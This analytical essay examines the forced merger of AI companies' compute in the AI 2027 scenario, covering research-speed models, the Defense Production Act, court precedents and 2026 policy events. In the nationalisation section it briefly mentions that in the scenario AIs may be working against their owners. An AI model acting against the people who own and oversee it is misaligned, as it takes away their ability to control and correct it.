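These figures cover algorithms only. The merged company could also train a larger model straight away, and that benefit doesn't depend on the exponent. Whitfill and colleagues, who consider both effects together, find that OpenAI's research and training compute grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025 as the length of the software tasks its AIs could complete. If that relationship holds, 2.5 times the compute would eventually let AIs complete tasks 2.5 times as long. This one-time gain would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't change the rate of growth afterwards.

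The formula treats compute as the only input to research, which rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version with human researchers, in which research effort depends on both compute and labour. If the two have equal weight, an exponent of 0.6 on research effort becomes 0.3 on compute, and the merger makes research 1.3 times as fast instead of 1.7 times.

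### Whether researchers can replace chips

With AI workers, labour can grow by a factor of hundreds while the number of chips stays the same. How much a merger speeds up research then depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, while below 1 they are complements and the scarce input limits progress.

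Researchers can get by with fewer experiments if they design them better or test ideas on small models first, but they eventually have to try the ideas at scale.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from what AI companies bought. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if compute and labour are good substitutes, companies should have started using a lot more compute per employee. From 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

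They then changed only their measure of compute, counting how many near-full-scale experiments a company could run. Such experiments need more compute every year because frontier models keep growing. With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

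The two results are very far apart, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments nearly constant in their data, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, since Epoch AI cites a much higher estimate for OpenAI in 2024. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job adverts and similar sources.

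A commenter on *Estimating the Substitutability Between Compute and Cognitive Labor*, an earlier version of the paper, doubts that companies' spending can show how well chips and researchers replace each other, because companies may not buy the mix that gives them the most research. The commenter guesses that Anthropic would get 1.5 times the output from doubling its researchers and only 1.18 times from doubling its chips, yet it spends more on chips. The guess about chips implies an exponent of 0.24, so a merger would make research about 1.2 times as fast.

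In the second version of the model, if the merged company uses its new chips for a proportionally larger model, each full-size experiment also needs more compute, so the company can run no more of them than before. The merger would speed up research only if the company kept its models smaller than its chips allowed and used the remaining compute to run more experiments.

Newer work doesn't settle the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists five things that could hold back AI research: human labour, data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running AIs. A merger would help with all three kinds of compute but would do little for data, and some staff might leave. For experiment compute, the paper relies on Whitfill and Wu's paper and one other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on when AI labour can replace human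 labour and leaves a full account of compute to later research.

### Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if you speed up only part of a job, the rest limits how much faster the whole job can go. Some critics use it to dispute the large research speedups in AI 2027. They argue that if gathering data from people takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed that up, research can never go more than ten times as fast.

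Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this would be true only if researchers had to keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. For example, an AI might be brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, the law seems to limit the gain to a factor of two. But if the AI's experiments teach researchers ten times as much, progress could easily be more than twice as fast. As for the data example, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect artificial data to replace much of what people now provide.

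I think this reply successfully answers the claim that there is a fixed cap, but a lot still depends on how much better than people an AI could be at choosing experiments, a skill researchers call research taste.

The evidence about research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times, with better choice of experiments accounting for a factor of 3.25. From this and other considerations, they judge that an AI at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best humans. A survey of differences among employees can't establish that a factor of 1,000 is possible, though AI may well be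 able to do much better than the best humans.

A merger helps with running experiments, the part of research that extra AI workers can't directly speed up. Suppose experiments take half of a project's time and AI makes everything else almost instant. The project then goes about twice as fast. If 2.5 times the compute also makes the experiments finish 2.5 times as fast, the project goes about five times as fast as it did originally.

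A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments, but its research may not go twice as fast. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and spreading one run over more chips shortens it only up to a point.

### Tight compute makes a merger useful and takeoff slow

The same shortage that makes rivals' chips valuable also slows down the takeoff that makes a government want to seize them. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula that makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. Research speed Y depends on labour L and compute K:

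Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). In Davidson's example, ρ is −0.2, which gives an elasticity of 0.83. At that elasticity, if compute stays fixed, research can't go more than 32 times as fast as it did at the start, however many AI workers a company has.

Suppose a company gets 30 times as many researchers, each working 30 times as fast, so that it has 900 times its former labour. It then gets 2.5 times its former compute through a merger. With labour and compute weighted equally, the formula gives these results:

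| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup from 900 times the labour | Further speedup from the merger |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first estimate) | About 300 times | 1.02 times |
| 0.83 (Davidson's example) | About 10 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate) | None | 2.5 times |

If labour can easily replace compute, takeoff is explosive and the merger barely speeds up research. If labour can't replace compute at all, the merger speeds up research by the full 2.5 times, but automating research doesn't speed it up, so no takeoff is under way.

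Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate is closest to the middle row. They expect a multiplier of 25 for a workforce of that size, partly because the AIs would be better researchers, which the table leaves out. In that case, a merger would be quite useful. The gain of 2.0 is probably too high, though, because the formula assumes that doubling both labour and compute always doubles the speed of research. In practice, people and AIs working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling both made research only about 1.5 times as fast, the gain from the merger would also fall to about 1.5.

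### What the AI Futures Model adds

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the takeoff forecast with a new model that does include experiment compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how the model follows one leading project through three stages, in which AI first automates coding, then research taste, and then improves itself beyond the human range. The leading project's compute grows over time, and the model divides it in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders.

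A merger would raise all three. More training compute makes the AIs more capable, which also improves their research taste. The effect on experiments is smaller than in the story's treaty appendix. The model treats coding labour and experiment compute as slight complements, and by default it raises experiment compute to the power of 0.65 before combining the two. When coding labour is abundant, the exponent on compute for the whole process approaches 0.65. So 2.5 times the compute would let the project do at most 1.8 times as much experimental work, and twice the compute at most 1.6 times. The gain would be smaller while labour was scarce.

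This seems to me the best available estimate of the immediate effect, mostly because the group had to make the number consistent with the rest of the model. But it is based partly on what researchers say they would do with more or fewer chips.

With Lifland's settings, the new model put the arrival of a superhuman coder about five years later than the old one had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about one year of the difference to including experiment compute, about one to slower expected growth in the leader's compute and staff, and the largest part, about two years, to a smaller boost from early AI research assistants.

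Takeoff is also slower in the new model. In the old model, each doubling of the speedup from AI took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only research taste were improving. Doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations. In others, AI progress stalls until the project gets more compute, which is when a merger would matter most.

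Lifland thinks the real takeoff would be somewhat faster than the model's, partly because a company with a huge AI workforce could switch to research that needs fewer chips. If so, the merger is worth less than the model implies, because the company would have less need for extra chips.

In 2026, the group updated its model to include the time taken by the training runs needed to put new algorithms into use. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), this change makes the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely. A merged company might gain a little by finishing these training runs sooner.

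With this change, the model can also be used to test policies that take compute away from AI developers. The group doesn't seem to have published a test in which one developer suddenly gets more. Its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down.

The expected dates have moved closer again. Kokotajlo estimates in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that AI already makes coding at AI companies twice as fast, that the amount by which this speedup exceeds 1 doubles every five months, and that AI could fully replace human coders once the speedup reaches 20 times. At that rate, this would happen in about 21 months, around spring 2028. The comparison with the pace of AI 2027 gives a date between mid-2027 and early 2028. So the choice the president faces in the story may not be far off, though takeoff would probably be slower than in the story.

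A much simpler model gives a similar picture of takeoff, but with later dates. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AIs can do, uses 8 parameters in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. If compute keeps growing at current rates, the model predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. Most of the simulations produce between 300 and 3,000 times as much research by 2035, even without the fully automated coding and superhuman taste that drive the fastest takeoffs. If automation took several years, whether the company could keep buying chips at the usual rate would matter much more than the nine months of growth that a merger brings forward.

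### The leader and the field

All these models cover only one developer. A merger that makes one developer faster may do very little for AI research as a whole, because it adds no chips. The rivals' experiments stop, and OpenBrain runs its own on the same chips.

How much OpenBrain gains also depends on how much it was already learning from those rivals. If their discoveries had stayed secret, the merger increases the share of the world's compute that benefits its research from 20% to 50%. If every discovery had leaked at once, its research already benefited from all 50%, and the merger adds almost nothing. If half of what the rivals learned had reached it, its research already benefited from the equivalent of 35%, so the merger raises this by a factor of 1.4 rather than 2.5. With an exponent of 0.6, that makes research 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.7 times.

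Nobody seems to have measured how much research leaks between AI companies. Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones, but *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports an analysis that puts their best models only about four months behind, and cautions that the true gap may be larger. If compute determined research speed and nothing leaked, Chinese companies should be falling steadily further behind. So either ideas spread fairly easily or the returns to compute are low, and either would make a merger less useful. Leaks would probably become rarer during a takeoff, as companies tightened security and kept their best models to themselves, so a merger might help more in late 2027 than this evidence suggests.

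For the field as a whole, a merger would reduce duplicated work, but it would also end whatever the closed companies were doing differently.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent records at prediction) how likely a much larger acceleration was: six years' worth of AI progress in some two-year period before 2029, counting both better algorithms and more compute. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought a big speedup in the growth of physical compute was unlikely, and expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements to models after their initial training.

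A merger could give one company such a jump in compute in a month, without adding to the world's supply. Research overall might even slow down for a while as engineers moved everything over. The president in AI 2027 would presumably accept a slowdown, since the merger is meant to keep OpenBrain ahead of DeepCent.

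## Could a government order it, and would it?

A president could probably use the Defense Production Act to send a large amount of compute to one developer for a while, if somebody paid for it. The Act gives much weaker support for forcing companies to sell their datacentres or shut down their AI projects for good. In 2026, the US government showed more interest in controlling AI companies than in merging them.

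### What the Act permits

The DPA used to be stronger. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, the 1950 Act had seven parts, and Congress let four expire in 1953. One of those four was the power to requisition property, the power that the August seizure plan in AI 2027 needs most. Many people still think the Act grants it. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a legal study by the former military appeals judge James Baker, describes how talk of the Act during the pandemic reinforced the belief that it lets a president "nationalize" industry.

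Four of the remaining powers matter for a merger:

- Priority orders. The president can make a company fill defence orders before its other orders. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes this as well established. The government uses it regularly, including for software.
- Allocation. The president can make capable companies accept contracts, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as national defence requires. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War. Baker found that it has barely used the power since.
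- Loans and purchases. The government can lend to companies, guarantee their loans, subsidise them or promise to buy what they make. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).
- Voluntary agreements. The president can invite competitors to plan together for national defence, and companies that carry out an approved agreement get a defence against antitrust claims. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) reports that the president used this power in June, when shortages of parts such as solid rocket motors were holding back weapons production.

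Most of the Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. A stopgap funding law signed in early September moved the date from September 30, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The U.S. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, so any lapse would probably be short, but one occurred as recently as autumn 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, though the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably still place priority orders under some existing ones.

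The power to make voluntary agreements does not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). So if Congress did nothing, the president would lose the power to compel AI companies but could still help them cooperate.

A House bill, approved 41–0 in committee in April, would renew the Act until 2031. It would also limit the president's use of priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit wouldn't do much to stop a merger, because the president declares national emergencies.

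### Testing the scenario against the law

In AI 2027, the president makes five companies close their AI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. A forced lease is much easier to justify than a forced sale.

The Pentagon could give OpenBrain a priority contract for defence AI. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a contractor passes its priority on to its suppliers, so OpenBrain could get compute ahead of other customers at Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which own most of the chips that AI developers use. These companies already rent out compute, so they would have trouble arguing that the government was demanding a product they don't sell.

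The companies supplying the compute could insist on being paid. The rules let a supplier refuse a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. OpenBrain's token payments would not meet those terms. The Pentagon's budget request for all Defense Production Act spending in the 2027 fiscal year is about $30.4 billion. Even at the lower price estimate, that would rent the compute for only about a month. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million also need an act of Congress, although the president can waive this in a national emergency.

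A forced sale has less support. Companies rarely sell working datacentres, so an order to sell one looks like an order for something the company doesn't supply. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a company reject such an order. Some federal agencies believe the Act covers these orders, but Baker disagrees and argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly.

The government would probably have to use its allocation power to close the rival projects. Commerce Department rules let the government direct a company to stop making an item or to use its facilities for something else. The president would first have to find that the material was scarce and critical, and that defence needs couldn't otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. AI chips might well meet these conditions in a takeoff. But the shortage would justify taking the chips but not banning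 the research, so a company that found other chips could presumably start again.

The DPA doesn't forbid the president from choosing a private company as the recipient, and government contractors routinely benefit from priority orders. The scale would worry a court. Under the major questions doctrine, judges are sceptical when the executive branch claims vast powers from vague wording, and the Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs. Reorganising the whole AI industry around one company seems at least as big a step. In the government's favour, the DPA is openly a law for directing the economy, and its allocation clause is very broad.

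Each part of the merger therefore has some legal basis if the government treats it as a temporary response to a chip shortage. The legal case weakens the longer the arrangement lasts, which is a problem for the scenario, in which OpenBrain keeps the compute.

### The steel seizure and the duty to pay

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to do this without authority from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion set out what has become the standard test in such cases, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act and weakest when the act goes against what Congress wants.

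The DPA still included its requisition power at the time, but Truman's lawyers admitted they hadn't used it because the procedure was too slow. Congress dropped the power a year later, so a president who wanted to seize datacentres today would have less support in the Act than Truman had for the mills. Giving one company's business to its competitor would also go much further than Truman did, since he left the mills with their owners and kept the same managers running them.

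The case also shows how quickly courts can act, since the Court ruled less than eight weeks after the seizure. In AI 2027, about five months pass between the merger and superintelligence, so judges could stop an illegal merger before it had served its purpose. They might even do so within days. Rozenshtein expects a company facing a DPA order to comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and to ask at once for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant that quickly.

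The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use, which can include transferring the property to a private company. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for a private redevelopment because the plan served a public purpose. Keeping ahead of China would surely count as a public purpose too. Courts don't usually block a taking that Congress has authorised if the owners can sue for payment afterwards. The duty to pay is therefore unlikely to stop a merger, but it could make one extremely expensive.

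The government might have to compensate companies for much more than their chips. During the Second World War, the army took over a laundry in Omaha. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the owner could claim for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant. AI companies that had to close their main projects would lose far more. In the scenario, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion in early 2028, so rivals that were only a few months behind it could plausibly claim trillions.

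### How much the companies' consent solves

The rival chief executives' promise not to sue removes the most obvious legal danger, and their cooperation would let the president rely on the DPA's weakest powers, where the law is clearest. The companies could voluntarily agree to pool their compute, with some protection from antitrust law. That protection may not cover a permanent sale, since these agreements are usually meant to let companies coordinate while they remain competitors.

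But the chief executives can't consent on everyone's behalf. A company that sells most of its assets normally needs the approval of its board and its shareholders. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and could deliver that approval alone. Other shareholders could still sue the directors for selling valuable compute at a token price, especially if the directors had gained seats on the committee that runs the merged project. Cloud companies and lenders would have to agree too.

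OpenBrain or the government could solve most of these problems by paying what the compute was worth. Shareholders would then have little to complain about, and the merger would look more like an ordinary acquisition, though an enormous one. The token payments are therefore a bigger legal weakness in the scenario than its use of the DPA.

The White House's plan for a seizure also pressures the executives to agree, which is a realistic way to use a doubtful power. Baker writes that the availability of potential authority is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation". A threat can work even if the government would probably lose in court, because a company that refuses risks criminal penalties, the loss of government contracts and months of uncertainty before a court rules.

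If the president failed to get consent, Congress could still change the law. jhallard argues that the DPA's current wording matters less than a sufficiently motivated government's ability to rewrite it. A new law authorising the merger would put the president in the strongest position under Jackson's test, leaving compensation as the main problem. Congress can act within weeks when it is frightened enough, as it did over Covid, but in AI 2027 the president never asks it to.

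### What the US government did in 2026

The closest real event to this scenario happened in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted those limits removed. On February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the government would use the Defense Production Act (DPA) if the company didn't agree by that Friday.

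This went much further than the government's previous use of the Act on AI companies, which only required them to report on their training and safety tests. The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) called the threat probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. Its legality depended on what the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted the existing model on different terms, the allocation power gave it a reasonable argument, though Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". If it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model without its safeguards, the result looked more like a new product, and the company could also have argued that the order violated its freedom of speech.

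Anthropic refused, and by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat, according to Lawfare, so no court had to decide. Hegseth instead labelled the company a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its services. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reports that the president told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. That evening OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Philipp Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. Earlier that week, prediction markets quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic and the Department of War* had put the chance that the government would use the DPA at 23% and the chance of the supply-chain label at 16%.

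Hegseth's demands were a move towards government control of Anthropic without a merger. He wanted better terms for the military and didn't ask for the company's compute or try to close its research. The dispute still makes one part of AI 2027 more believable, because senior officials publicly threatened a leading AI company with the DPA over a contract, with no emergency under way.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic also gives a reason to doubt that the government would order a merger. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other companies were willing to take its place. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and OpenAI was ready to sign within hours. After a merger, the government would have only one supplier, and a refusal would be much harder to deal with. Officials who like to use competition between AI companies as leverage may not want to give that up,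 unless they are confident of controlling the merged company directly.

The threat also drew a warning from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim that using the Act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). That support matters because Congress has to keep renewing the Act.

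The government next used the DPA to subsidise energy companies. In April, the president declared natural gas supply and transport essential to national defence, which allowed the government to fund them. By October, some of the money was going to a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). More gas may help to power datacentres, but the subsidy doesn't move any compute between AI developers.

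In a request to the leaders of Congress in May, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote about a shortage of "strategic compute", meaning chips, datacentres, energy and staff that the government could use to run advanced AI for national security. He compared strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil, and gave the example of a supercomputer at Los Alamos that was ready to run an OpenAI model when researchers needed it.

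The letter doesn't ask for rivals' chips, and the compute would be for using AI models rather than developing them. The arrangement would give the government more control over compute without merging companies' compute, and might leave developers with fewer chips. However, a president who wanted to allocate compute would have to show that it was scarce and essential to defence, and a letter from a leading AI company making that argument would be helpful evidence.

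The president's actions in the autumn are mixed evidence. In October the president announced a task force on advanced AI, which could help the government prepare to take more control but is far from a plan to combine companies. In November the president rejected robust regulation of AI. That makes ordinary legal control less likely, but it is weaker evidence against a merger than it seems, because the president in AI 2027 also prefers to leave companies alone until China catches up.

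This administration's share purchases may be a better guide to how it likes to gain influence. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) counts 40 companies that the government has bought stakes in over little more than a year. The purchases began with 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, which made the government its largest shareholder. Much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants the government had already promised Intel. The administration has also told defence contractors to stop buying back their own shares and to limit their chief executives' pay, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026).

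The legal basis for the government's equity stakes is uncertain. In a hearing described by Lawfare, one senator pointed out that the DPA doesn't mention buying equity. The government took the stakes anyway, which suggests that doubtful legal authority wouldn't by itself prevent a merger if the companies agreed to it. But a government that mainly wants influence would find it much easier to take a stake than to force a merger, because a shareholder can influence an AI company's decisions without having to move its chips, persuade its staff to stay or choose which rival gets the compute.

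None of these events is a clear step towards a forced merger, but they are only modest evidence against one. In the story, a sudden threat to America's lead during a takeoff triggers the merger, and nothing like that happened in 2026.

### The argument over nationalisation

Nationalisation became a more common topic in 2026, but most people who argue about it mean something other than the merger in AI 2027.

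The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues from the left that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that a few very rich people shouldn't own it while everyone else's jobs and freedom are at stake. Some readers took this as a call to bail the companies out. Ackerman replied three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that the owners should get "$20 and bus fare". This shows what Ackerman thinks they deserve, but it couldn't work as a legal plan because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. In Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, Ackerman also considers the DPA as a possible route and accepts that the steel case limits it.

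In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a more conditional case. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic began with a promise to develop AI for humanity's benefit, then gave in to the same commercial pressures as everyone else. They propose nationalizing the companies in a financial collapse, when they would be cheap, whereas the president in AI 2027 acts when the companies are close to their most valuable.

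Opponents object to government control in general. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that every major technology eventually brings demands for central management or public ownership, and that the reasons given are always safety, security, jobs and sharing the wealth. This is a good reason not to assume that AI is special. It is less persuasive about the scenario in AI 2027, where AIs can do nearly all research and may be working against their owners, which was not true of earlier technologies.

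In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the law itself, which has grown from a wartime measure into a way for presidents of both parties to support favoured industries. Jennifer Huddleston, also at Cato, considers the threat to Anthropic an overreach that would also show other companies what the government is willing to do to them. A forced merger would give both more to object to, because the government would be favouring one company over its direct competitors.

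The Atlantic's *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?* is closer to a forecast. According to Claw Times, it draws on about a dozen conversations with former officials, AI policy experts and legal scholars, and describes outcomes from full nationalisation to utility-style regulation. It treats full nationalisation as very unlikely and more federal oversight as likely. This forecast fits the events of 2026 well.

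A forced merger like the one in AI 2027 has no obvious political constituency. Ackerman wants the public to own AI, and would presumably oppose a president giving five companies' chips to a sixth. Thierer and Cato want the government to stay out. The natural supporters are national security officials and the company that receives the compute. Their support could be enough in a secret emergency, but they would struggle to get a law through Congress. The merger therefore depends heavily on the president acting quickly and the other companies complying.

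### China's actual policy

China doesn't appear to have begun the merger that AI 2027 dated to mid-2026, but it does have a looser policy of pooling compute. Since 2022, a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" has steered new datacentres towards eight regional hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap power. The government also wants to link datacentres into a national network, so that companies elsewhere can rent capacity from them. The policy aims to make compute available to many users, and companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba continue to develop competing models. If China's leaders later decided to back a single developer, the hubs and the network would make it easier to redirect compute to that developer.
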